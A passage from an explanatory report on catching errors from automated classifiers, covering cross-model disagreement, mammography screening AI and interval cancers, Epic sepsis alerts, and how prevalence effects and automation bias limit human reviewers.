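A second signal can also come from a different description of the case. In *The record is part of the task*, Ihshaish, Mayhew and colleagues (2026) used reports from NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects voluntary accounts of safety problems. Each case has the reporter's narrative and a much shorter synopsis by an analyst. The researchers trained one classifier on each kind of text to decide whether the main problem was with the aircraft itself.

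The two classifiers disagreed on 11.3% of the test cases. The researchers compared two review queues by how many of the synopsis classifier's errors each caught. One queue put the disagreements first, and the other put the synopsis classifier's least confident cases first. The figures below are averages over three training runs. Because the synopsis classifier's error rate was about 11%, even a perfect queue could catch only about 45% of its errors at the smallest budget.

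| Budget | Disagreement first | Lowest confidence first |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25.0% | 19.5% |
| 10% | 42.1% | 35.5% |
| 20% | 64.9% | 58.9% |
| 30% | 78.2% | 73.6% |

Disagreement between the two classifiers did better at every budget from 1% to 30%, but they sometimes agreed on a wrong answer. They agreed on 88.7% of cases and were wrong on 6.9% of those, or about 6% of all cases. The other classifier therefore shared more than half of the synopsis classifier's errors.

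The result is exploratory because the researchers planned the comparison after seeing other results. They also balanced the data so that half the cases were aircraft problems, which changes both the error rate and the share of disagreements. The analyst who writes the synopsis also assigns the category used as the correct label. The method could therefore help check categories already assigned, but not screen new reports, which wouldn't have a synopsis yet.

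Some apparent errors are problems with the labels. In another part of the study, reviewers from GE Aerospace and a university examined 168 repair reports that a classifier had supposedly misclassified. In 126 of them, the reviewers judged that the prediction fitted the technician's description but not the record of replaced parts that supplied the label. Seeing both the prediction and the label may have influenced them. Still, a second signal that does not flag such cases may be correct.

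### Does it help if the mistakes differ?

These studies suggest that a second signal helps when its mistakes differ from the detector's. If a second model repeats the detector's mistake, the two agree, so no disagreement prompts a review. In the running example, if a second model repeated 60 of the 150 confident errors, disagreement could expose at most the other 90, which would raise the limit on the share of errors caught from 70% to 88%.

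How often models share mistakes depends on the task and on how researchers count. Tan and colleagues found that Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models in a large benchmark collection were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and more often if both were generally accurate. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

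These percentages aren't directly comparable. The 9.6% covers every question on which the first model made a self-consistent error, including those the second model answered correctly. The other two cover only questions that several models got wrong. Wrong answers are also more likely to match in multiple-choice tests. With four options, two models that both answer wrongly would choose the same option a third of the time by chance if the wrong options were equally likely to be chosen.

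Even so, agreement between models is weak evidence that an answer is correct. A majority vote of 15 models on Colombian law was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and two of three Claude models gave the same wrong answers to difficult science questions more often than chance would explain. The models were highly confident in these answers, but the comparison covered only 46 questions.

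Besides making different mistakes from the detector, the second signal has to be good at telling errors from correct outputs, particularly where the detector is confident. A random score's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's, but ranking outputs by it is the same as reviewing them at random.

Most experiments that bring in a different model as reviewer also change how capable the reviewer is. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts written by one model. Two reviews by that model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by it and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4's greater capability rather than from its being a different model. A cheaper model from another developer was no better than the original model.

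Tan and colleagues added a second model's activations to a probe for Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors, varying the second model's size and family separately. The original probe had an AUROC of 0.825. Adding a small model from another family raised it to 0.845, a large model from the same family to 0.869, and a large model from another family to 0.879. In this comparison, size mattered more than family. Metzger's results on Pali translations are consistent with this, since much of the stronger judges' advantage disappeared when he replaced them with models closer in ability to the translators.

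Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, reached a partly different conclusion. In their method, a second model reads the first model's answer without writing its own, and the review score is how improbable the answer's words are under the second model. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, this score had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. The improvement didn't depend on how much more accurate the second model was, which they took as a sign that different designs were enough. On trivia questions, though, a stronger second model helped. For some pairs of models, the first model's own uncertainty worked better. When Qwen-7B checked Llama-1B's answers to questions with a supporting text, the second model's score had an AUROC of 0.69, compared with about 0.81 for Llama's own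 uncertainty.

With a fixed budget, the second signal must also find more errors than the reviews it replaces. Suppose the last 200 of the 1,000 reviews in the running example find 20 errors, a yield of 10%. Giving those reviews to a second queue finds ten more errors if its yield is 15%, but ten fewer if its yield is 5%, even if the detector was sure about every error the second queue finds. PairAudit's paired reviews test whether the second queue has the higher yield.

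### What a second signal costs

The methods differ mainly in what an organization must already have.

| Signal | Labels | Access or data | Extra work for each output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | None | The model's output probabilities | One more reading by the same model |
| Agreement among resamples | None | The model's answers | Several more answers, eight in Wang's study |
| Internal probe | Graded answers from the same task | The model's activations | Almost none |
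| Second model's surprise | None | A second model's word probabilities | One reading by the second model |
| Probe on a second model | Graded answers from the same task | Both models' activations | One reading by the second model |
| PairAudit | Labelled training cases, plus 5–7% of the budget in the main tests | Connections between cases | One comparison with neighbouring cases |
| Second record | Labelled cases to train a second classifier | Two descriptions of each case | One more classification |

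Labels are hardest to get when the data have just changed, which is also when a probe needs retesting. PairAudit reduces the problem by using labels that reviewers produce anyway, but it can only choose between two queues, and both may be poor.

A company that uses a commercial model through an online service usually can't read the model's activations, so it can't use a probe on that model. Wang concludes that this leaves only self-assessment and word probabilities, but Gorbett and Jana's method needs only the text of the question and answer, so the company could run a small open model to check the commercial model's answers. Gorbett and Jana tested only models of up to 8 billion parameters, so it is uncertain whether a small model can usefully check a much stronger one.

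## Medical screening and alerts, where follow-up reveals the misses

Breast-screening services eventually learn which of the women they sent home had cancer, whereas a news site may never learn which of its unreviewed comments were toxic. An overlooked tumour usually keeps growing until a doctor finds it. Researchers can then look up the software's score for the original scan and count the misses among women who had no further check.

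An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a negative screening result but before the next scheduled screening. The length of the interval depends on the programme. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, count cancers diagnosed between two screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last screening. The UK invites women only every three years, so British studies follow them for longer.

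In much of this research, radiologists make the original decision and the software supplies only the review score. The errors are the radiologists' misses, and researchers want to know how many a second look at the highest-scoring scans could catch. In other designs, the software clears some scans or raises an alarm that clinicians check. The arithmetic is the same in each case. If everyone counts as healthy until someone flags them, the errors are the people who have the disease, the error rate is the share of people who have it, and error capture is what doctors call sensitivity.

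### Which cancers count as misses

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's mammography software on the scans of 115,973 women from five British screening services and followed the women's records for 39 months. Doctors found 2,001 cancers in that time: 876 at the original screening, 336 between screenings and 789 at the next round three years later.

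The services had recalled 4.0% of the women for further tests, and the software flagged 6.5%. The table shows how the results change as later cancers are added. The middle figure for the software and all the figures for the services are calculated from the published counts and rates.

| Cancers counted | Number | Found by the services at the original screening | Flagged by the software |
|---|---|---|---|
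| Found at the original screening | 876 | 100% | 91% |
| The same plus interval cancers | 1,212 | 72% | 73% |
| The same plus cancers found at the next round | 2,001 | 44% | 54% |

The services score 100% in the first row by definition, because the only cancers counted are those that radiologists found. Software can at best match that score. A scan that only the software flagged counts as a false alarm even if the woman had cancer, because nobody did the tests that would have shown it.

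Counting interval cancers corrects part of this bias. Adding the next round's cancers corrects more of it but introduces the opposite bias. Some of those tumours probably didn't exist three years earlier, so radiologists couldn't have missed them. The number of cancers that the services overlooked therefore lies between zero and 1,125, and follow-up alone can't narrow that range.

Loss to follow-up tends to distort the residual error rate more than capture. Suppose a registry is missing a tenth of interval cancers, perhaps because some women moved away. The residual error rate, measured as interval cancers per 1,000 women, will be a tenth too low. But capture, the share of interval cancers in the top 5% of scores, will be about right if the unrecorded cases had typical scores, because the numerator and denominator shrink together.

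Confirming that a high score was a false alarm can take even longer than finding a miss. For *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, Norwegian researchers selected scans that two radiologists had passed but the software had scored in the top 5%. They counted a scan as cancer-free only if the woman's next two screening rounds were also negative, which could take six years.

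### A second look at scans that readers had passed

Dembrower and colleagues simulated this kind of second look in 2020 with Swedish screening data. According to *AI software can cut screening mammography workload*, on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, they used software scores to rank scans that radiologists had judged negative. The top 1% included 24 of 200 later interval cancers (12%), and the top 5% included 53 (27%). The same two groups included 14% and 35% of the 347 cancers found at the next screening round.

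They also examined how many of the lowest-scoring scans could go unread by a radiologist. The lowest 60% of scores included none of the cancers that screening had found, the lowest 70% included 0.3% of them, and the lowest 80% included 2.6%. These percentages fit a total of about 350 cancers, and finding none among 350 is compatible with a true share of up to about 1%. The percentages also leave out interval cancers, some of which may have been in the lowest 60%. A service that stopped reading those scans would find nearly as many cancers as before, but the unread scans could still include cancers.

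A British team led by Fiona Gilbert later studied interval cancers with Mirai, a model that estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer from her mammogram. The team used consecutive negative scans from two screening sites, according to HealthManagement's *DL Risk Scores Flag Interval Cancers in Breast Screening*. The ASCO Post's *Deep Learning and Mammography for Identifying Interval Breast Cancers* gives the share of three-year interval cancers at four cut-offs. The table lists these shares beside the Swedish results and those of Kelly and colleagues, whose ranking included every scan, not just the negative ones.

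| Software and programme | Share of scans selected | Interval cancers captured |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish simulation | 1% | 12% |
| Swedish simulation | 5% | 27% |
| Mirai, UK | 1% | 3.6% |
| Mirai, UK | 5% | 14.5% |
| Mirai, UK | 10% | 26.1% |
| Mirai, UK | 20% | 42.4% |
| Google's software, UK | 6.5% | 25.0% |

Mirai caught about half as many interval cancers as the Swedish software at a budget of 5%, but the comparison is unfair because British women wait longer between screenings than Swedish women, so more of their interval cancers probably started after the scan. Mirai also looks better when researchers count other cancers too. *Proportion of Cancers Identified in AI High-Risk Tiers* (2026), a list of studies compiled by DenseBreast-info, reports that 41.5% of the women with cancer in one group of hospitals had Mirai scores in the top 10%.

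Allegretto reports in *Mirai shows promise for detecting interval breast cancers* that Gilbert's team suggested further tests for the top 20% of women could find over 40% of interval cancers. If interval cancers are as common as in Kelly and colleagues' data, at about 2.9 per 1,000 women, the service would test roughly 160 women for each interval cancer in that group, or about 120 if it tested only the top 5%. Both figures assume that the extra test would find all of these cancers months or years before a doctor did, so the real yield would be lower.

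*Artificial Intelligence Could Help Prioritize Mammograms for Faster Follow-Up* (Miglioretti, 2026) reports that the 2% of scans with the highest scores held half of all screen-detected cancers. The study covered 3,468 scans from one Californian centre, so the top 2% was about 69 scans, which held 10 of the 20 cancers (50%, with a 95% interval of 27% to 73%). Miglioretti and her colleagues wanted to know which scans to read while the woman was still in the building, so that she could have further tests the same day, and the ranking looks useful for that. But radiologists had already found all 20 cancers, so the result doesn't show whether the ranking would catch cancers they overlook.

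Only five women in the study had a cancer diagnosed within a year of a negative result. AuntMinnie's *AI triage flags half of screen-detected cancers in top 2% of scans* gives each program's AUROC with and without these five, so we can estimate how well each program ranked them. Including them lowers the first program's AUROC from 0.952 to 0.852, which implies an AUROC of about 0.45 for the five alone, no better than chance. The second program's AUROC falls only from 0.908 to 0.907, which implies about 0.90 for the five. Five cancers are far too few to establish that one program is better at finding misses, but they do show that two programs can perform similarly on the cancers radiologists caught and very differently on the ones they missed.

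### Cancers that left no sign on the scan

A second reader might not have found the tumour even when the software gave a high score to a scan that preceded an interval cancer. The software may have reacted to something else, or the tumour may have been invisible.

Moshina, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, investigated this with 46 interval cancers from Norway. Three radiologists looked again at the screening images, this time knowing where the cancer had appeared. They sorted the cases as follows:

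| What the radiologists saw at the site of the cancer | Cancers |
|---|---|
| An obvious finding, and so a potential reader error | 8 (17%) |
| A subtle finding that would not necessarily justify recall | 10 (22%) |
| A non-specific finding that did not justify recall | 9 (20%) |
| Nothing that justified recall | 19 (41%) |

If a service sends high-scoring scans back to radiologists, they could realistically find at most 18 of these 46 cancers (39%). Only eight of the misses were plain mistakes. Even the figure of 18 may be too high, since a faint shadow is easier to notice once you know that a tumour grew there.

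The software's catch rate also falls as the standard becomes stricter. It gave 27 of the 46 scans an intermediate or high score. In 16 of those 27, its top-scoring mark was in the right place, and in 10 of those 16, the radiologists had also seen an obvious or subtle finding. The software therefore caught 59%, 35% or 22% of the interval cancers, depending on what counts as a catch. Moshina and colleagues estimate that software might help doctors diagnose about a fifth of them earlier.

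Kelly and colleagues' figures need a similar downward adjustment. Google's software flagged 25.0% of interval cancers but marked the precise lesion in only 58.1% of those, or about 15% of all interval cancers. A recall could still have led to the right diagnosis in some of the other flagged cases, because the software picked the correct breast 88% of the time.

Whether an invisible cancer lowers the ceiling depends on how the reviewers check for it. Radiologists who reread the same image can't find a cancer that isn't visible on it. A different test might, which is why the Swedish simulation study proposed sending the highest-scoring women to an expanded assessment that included magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). But MRI would also miss a tumour that began after the screening date. In the Norwegian review, doctors diagnosed 17 of the 19 cancers in the last group more than a year after screening,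 which suggests that some were absent or tiny at screening.

### What the MASAI trial established

Retrospective studies can show which scans a program would have selected, but no women were called back because of those selections. MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden, used the software in actual screening. Gommers and colleagues report its final results for 105,934 women, who were assigned either to standard reading by two radiologists or to a workflow in which software determined whether one or two radiologists read each scan. The software also marked suspicious areas for the readers.

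The budget here was a small number of second readings. According to ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half*, radiologists made 61,248 readings in the software group and 109,692 in the control group, or about 1.2 and 2.1 readings per woman. At least one radiologist read every scan, so at most about 16% of scans in the software group can have had a second reading.

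The software group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women and the control group had 1.76, or about 82 and 93 cancers. MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin set in advance. The margin was 20%, so the researchers had to rule out an interval cancer rate more than 1.2 times the control group's. The observed ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is just below 1.2, so the new method passed.

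The trial doesn't show that the software reduced interval cancers, because the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the same result in absolute terms, a decrease of 0.21 per 1,000, with a confidence interval from a decrease of 0.70 to an increase of 0.28. Some coverage omitted this uncertainty. For example, Kohli (2026) writes in *AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening* that the software reduces later diagnoses by 12%. The trial supports the more modest but still valuable conclusion that radiologists did 44% less reading and interval cancers did not rise by more than the margin.

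The size of the margin is a judgment. A 20% margin, applied to the control group's rate, would allow about 0.35 extra interval cancers per 1,000 women, or 35 in a programme that screens 100,000. Someone who finds that unacceptable would need a larger trial with a stricter margin.

Sensitivity was higher in the software group than in the control group (80.5% against 73.8%), a statistically significant difference (p = 0.031). Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. It can rise because fewer cancers were missed or because screening found more cancers of any kind, and in MASAI it rose mostly because screening found more. The published rates imply that screening found about 80 more cancers in the software group (about 340 against 260), while there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers.

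So most of the additional cancers would not otherwise have appeared within two years. The next screening round might have found many of them, in which case those women gain an earlier diagnosis. Some may never have caused illness. Longer follow-up could at least partly separate these groups. Gommers and colleagues also report fewer invasive interval cancers in the software group (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48). These differences are encouraging, but the researchers did not test them statistically. The false-alarm result looks reassuring, since specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the service correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

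MASAI's figures aren't enough to calculate error capture for the second readings, which would require knowing which cancers the first reader missed and how many of those the second reader caught. The trial measured a whole workflow, including the marks on the images, the score shown to the radiologist, the consensus meetings and the tests after recall. The marks could have helped even where only one person read the scan, and a low score could have made that person less careful. A hospital that copied the rule for second readings but left out the marks might not get the same result.

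### Leaving scans unread

In MASAI, at least one radiologist read every scan. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2026) tested a strategy in Spain in which radiologists do not read scans that software rates as low-risk. The prospective trial included 31,301 women and applied both this strategy and standard double reading to each woman's scan.

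AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports on an AI screening strategy in which radiologists read only about a third of the scans. The strategy found 15% more cancers than standard reading and recalled nearly 15% more women, and the share of recalled women who had cancer stayed about the same. The service would save reading time, but some of that saving would go to further tests for the extra women recalled.

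Applying both strategies to the same women rules out chance differences between groups, and every cancer that only one strategy caught counts in that strategy's favour. But if the service recalls a woman when either strategy flags her, every interval cancer is one that both strategies missed, so the count of interval cancers can't distinguish the strategies as it could in MASAI. The Spanish detection figures therefore don't replace a comparison of interval cancers between women whose scans no radiologist read and women whose scans two radiologists read.

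### Cut-offs in a new clinic

Follow-up takes years, but a screening service has to set its cut-off on the first day. In 2023, Kelly and colleagues set initial cut-offs for screening software at two London services, using data collected around 2016. The software ran in the background and did not affect the women's care. Within about two weeks, it was flagging 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The researchers raised the cut-offs, after which the software flagged 6.7% and 10%.

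They could correct the workload quickly because it shows up at once, but they had no such immediate check on the misses. With 73 screen-detected cancers among 9,266 women and large variation from week to week, a fall in sensitivity could have gone unnoticed for a long time.

Equipment can shift the scores too. In the earlier part of the study, the software flagged 10.9% of women scanned on a newer machine from one manufacturer and 6.3% of those scanned on its older model. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* reports a median score of 10 for scans from Siemens machines and 3 for those from Philips machines. The average difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, breast density and other factors. A service applying one cut-off to both would review too many scans from one machine and too few from the other. Ranking each machine's scans separately would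 even out the workload but also hide any real difference in risk between the two groups of women.

Counting a review budget in scans can also hide how the work is divided among staff. Kelly and colleagues simulated replacing the second reader with the software. Ordinary readings fell by 46%, but the software disagreed with the first reader so often that readings by the panel that settles disagreements (arbitration) rose by 60%. Total reader time fell by 32%. Some services let radiographers do ordinary readings but not arbitration, so their radiologists could end up with more work.

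### Hospital sepsis alerts

Follow-up labels for sepsis, in which an infection leads to organ failure, arrive within hours or days instead of years. Epic, which makes electronic health record software, sells American hospitals a model that recalculates each patient's sepsis risk every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the risk passes a cut-off. Staff check the alerts, and patients without one get ordinary care.

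In 2021 Andrew Wong and his colleagues published an evaluation of the first version at the University of Michigan, covering more than 38,000 hospital stays. According to a summary by Patient Safety Solutions, the model raised alerts for 18% of patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis. About 12% of the alerted patients had sepsis. Random alerts for 18% of patients would have missed 82% of those with sepsis, so the model's ranking was only a little better than chance.

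Per 1,000 hospital stays, about 180 had an alert. Of those, 22 involved sepsis, while another 44 sepsis cases had no alert. Capture overstates the value of a review queue when somebody else is already finding the same cases. Doctors had often recognized the infection themselves, so not all 22 patients benefited from the alert. Only 7% of the sepsis patients were both flagged by the model and late in receiving antibiotics, which is about five of the 180 alerts.

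Other hospitals got quite different results with the first version. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external tests with AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. The workload was also unstable. According to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, the University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses said there were too many.

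#### The second version

Epic released a revised model in 2022 that hospitals can tune to their own patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. For each health system, they chose the cut-off that caught 60% of sepsis cases and measured how many false alarms it produced.

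The share of visits flagged and the last row below are calculated from their figures.

| | University of Michigan | Oregon Health & Science University | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, as a share of visits analysed | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Cut-off that caught 60% | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Visits flagged | 19% | 15% | 8% | 5% |
| Yield | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the analysis | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
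| Capture if those cases count as misses | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

The new version outperformed the old one at every site. When the old model caught 60% of cases, only 7% to 14% of the visits it flagged involved sepsis. The cut-off needed to catch the same share of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a hospital shouldn't simply use another hospital's setting.

The last two rows matter more than the headline figure. Epic advises against using scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. A hospital that wants to know how much of its sepsis the model can flag in advance should count them. Doing so lowers capture at Michigan from 60% to about 42%. But these patients could meet the criteria so early only because staff had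 already ordered tests and antibiotics, so an alert might have added little.

Counting visits also understates the work, because one patient can trigger many alerts. Wong and colleagues calculated that staff would have to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within the next 12 hours, but only 4 to 8 to find one who developed it at any time during the stay. A reader comparing two sepsis models therefore has to check which period each evaluation used. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours substantially reduced the number of alerts, but most of the remaining ones were still false.

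#### Labels that depend on treatment

An interval cancer appears whether or not anyone suspected it, but most sepsis labels depend more on what staff suspected. Wong and colleagues used a standard definition, Sepsis-3, under which a patient counts as infected only if staff ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody recognized or treated doesn't appear in the data. These are the misses a hospital would most like to know about, and leaving them out probably makes both the doctors and the model look better.

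Alerts can also cause false alarms to be counted as correct. If an alert prompts a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, a patient whose organ failure has another cause may then meet the definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk and point out that sepsis rates did not change after the new model arrived, and that all four systems had already been using alerts from the old one. This makes it less likely that the switch had a large effect, but it can't rule out an effect common to both models.

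The choice of definition may also favour one version. The University of Michigan researchers who tested the first version disagreed with Epic over what counts as sepsis. University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes one of them calling a definition based on billing codes alone "imprecise". Epic trained the second version on Sepsis-3, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, so part of its improvement may come from training on the definition the evaluators used. To find the patients that definition leaves out, doctors would have to read the records of people who had neither an alert nor treatment.

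## What human reviewers catch and miss

Error capture counts the errors that reach a reviewer, who may still overlook some. The reviewer detection rate, r, is the share of queued errors that reviewers find and correct. If r is 80% in the running example, the moderators correct 200 of the 250 errors in their queue, and 300 of the 500 total errors remain.

Moderators can also change outputs that were right. If they spoil 2% of the 750 correct outputs they read, they create 15 new errors, which brings the total to 315. If s is the share of correct outputs that reviewers spoil, the number of errors that a review removes from N outputs is:

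N × [r × πR(b) − s × (b − πR(b))]

Here the moderators correct 200 errors and introduce 15, a net reduction of 185. The overall error rate falls from 5% to 3.15%, compared with 2.5% under a perfect reviewer. The queue still contains 65 errors, including 50 that the moderators missed and the 15 they introduced. That is 6.5% of the queue, more than twice the 2.8% among unreviewed outputs, so a reviewed output isn't necessarily safer than an unreviewed one.

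Spoiled outputs matter most where errors are scarce. If the same moderators also read the other 9,000 outputs, they would correct 200 of the 250 errors there but spoil 175 of the 8,750 correct outputs, for a net reduction of only 25 errors. Reviewing an output that has a probability y of being wrong removes ry errors on average and adds s(1 − y), so review reduces errors only if y is above s/(r + s), which is about 2.4% here.

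### Rare errors are easier to miss

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for tools among other objects on a noisy background. Participants missed 7% of the tools when 50% of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. When tools were rare, they also took much less time to decide, correctly, that an image had none. When Wolfe's group repeated the test with X-ray images of baggage, participants missed 20% of targets when 50% of the images contained one and 46% when 2% did.

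Professionals miss rare targets too. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a hospital's screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers (30%). When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, they missed an average of 6 (12%). In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) found that 125 screeners also missed a larger share of targets when prevalence was 5% or less than when it was 50%.

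Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. People may stop looking sooner when targets are rare, or demand stronger evidence before reporting one. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that some misses may come from a habit of answering "no" too quickly. Dewis, Hout and colleagues blame lapses of attention, based on an experiment with 60 people from the general population (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, 2026).

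A queue can also contain many targets overall but few of a particular kind. Stephen Mitroff and Adam Biggs studied a baggage-screening game in which players had to find 78 kinds of illegal item. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Moderators whose queue consists mostly of wrongly removed jokes might therefore overlook the occasional coded threat.

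### Does a ranked queue help reviewers?

In the running example, errors make up 5% of a random sample and 25% of the ranked queue. If the prevalence effect applies, moderators should find a larger share of the errors in the ranked queue. Suppose r is 70% in the random sample and 80% in the ranked queue. The ranked queue then leads to 200 corrections and the random sample to 35, a ratio of nearly six. A test with a perfect reviewer would give a ratio of five.

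The closest thing to a direct test is a study of breast screening in Stockholm, *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024). It used mammograms from 758 women, half of whom were diagnosed with cancer within two years. Three radiologists read the mammograms without knowing how common cancer was in the sample, and the researchers compared their decisions with the original ones from routine screening. Six weeks later, the three read the same mammograms again with the help of AI software.

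The last two columns below apply each set of rates to the running example's queue of 250 errors and 750 correct outputs. They assume that reviewers spoil correct outputs at the same rate as healthy women are recalled.

| Reading | Cancers found | Healthy women recalled | Errors corrected | Correct outputs spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine screening | 61% | 2% | 153 | 12 |
| Half with cancer, no AI | 81% | 33% | 203 | 245 |
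| Half with cancer, with AI | 75% | 14% | 187 | 105 |

Without AI, the study radiologists found a third more cancers than the original readers but recalled about 20 times as many healthy women. They got 562 of 758 decisions right, compared with 605 for the original readers. This suggests they became more willing to raise an alarm rather than better at telling cancer from healthy tissue. In screening, a false alarm leads to further tests, which can correct the mistake. Moderators who overruled the detector this freely would create more errors than they corrected.

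The comparison probably exaggerates the effect. The study used different radiologists from the original screening, and they could not see earlier images or the women's histories. A prevalence of 50% is also twice the share of errors in the running example's queue. None of these experiments tested the effect directly by giving the same reviewers the same errors, once in a ranked queue and once in a random sample, with the machine's answer visible both times. The prevalence effect is a good reason to expect a higher r from a ranked queue, but anyone who measures r there should also measure s.

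### Accepting the machine's answer

Unlike the people searching for tools, who had no answer in front of them, a moderator usually sees the detector's decision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. Automation bias lowers r when a reviewer approves a wrong output but would have judged the case correctly without seeing it.

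*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Before rating each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
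|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

(Al-Bazzaz and colleagues cite this study as showing that readers followed wrong advice in 20% to 45% of cases. That appears to be a slip, since those were roughly the shares they got right.)

The last column amounts to a reviewer detection rate. With an r of 19.8%, moderators in the running example would correct about 50 of the 250 errors in their queue, no more than perfect reviewers would find in a random sample of the same size. But the experiment may understate how many errors reviewers would catch in a queue, because the radiologists had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row, whereas people who work through a list of suspect outputs have been warned to expect errors. A rating can also be one step off without changing the patient's treatment.

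Experience gave more protection against the software's false marks in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the software marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 23% of scans as unremarkable, down from 63% without AI. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable with and without AI. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings.

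People who do the task for a living may be less susceptible to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies without such evidence used experts on tasks from their own work. The pattern is plausible, but it depends on a small number of quite different studies, and Dratsch and colleagues found a large effect among experts reading mammograms.

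There is much less evidence on people who check language models' answers. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that fluent, assured text makes people more likely to accept a wrong answer, but found no study that had tested this directly. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) gave trainee radiologists risk estimates from a language model, some of them wrong, and counted automation bias whenever a trainee's answer matched a wrong estimate. Some trainees would have made the same mistake without help, so measuring how much the model's estimates lowered r requires a comparison with unaided answers.

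Automation bias can also lead people to reverse correct decisions they have already made. When Al-Bazzaz and colleagues added the software, the more experienced reader withdrew 102 alarms and raised only four new ones. Of the withdrawals, 70 were correct and 32 were for women who had cancer. Both readers withdrew alarms most often when the signs were subtle, and hardly ever when they had been nearly certain of cancer. After discussing the doubtful cases together, the radiologists missed 39 cancers that they had found without AI, and found 16 that they had missed without it. They also recalled 71 fewer healthy women. The software had been set to match radiologists in routine screening, and using it moved the readers' decisions back towards that standard.

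### When more review makes results worse

Sending more cases to a perfect reviewer never adds errors. In a 2024 conference paper, *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*, Konuk, Welch and colleagues tested whether this holds with real doctors' judgments. Their models classified ovarian tumours in ultrasound images from 3,652 patients at 20 centres, and the results were checked against laboratory examination of the tissue. Sixty-six doctors took part, and about 14 assessed each case. The researchers let a model decide the cases it was most certain about, used a doctor's judgment for the rest, and varied the share that went to doctors.

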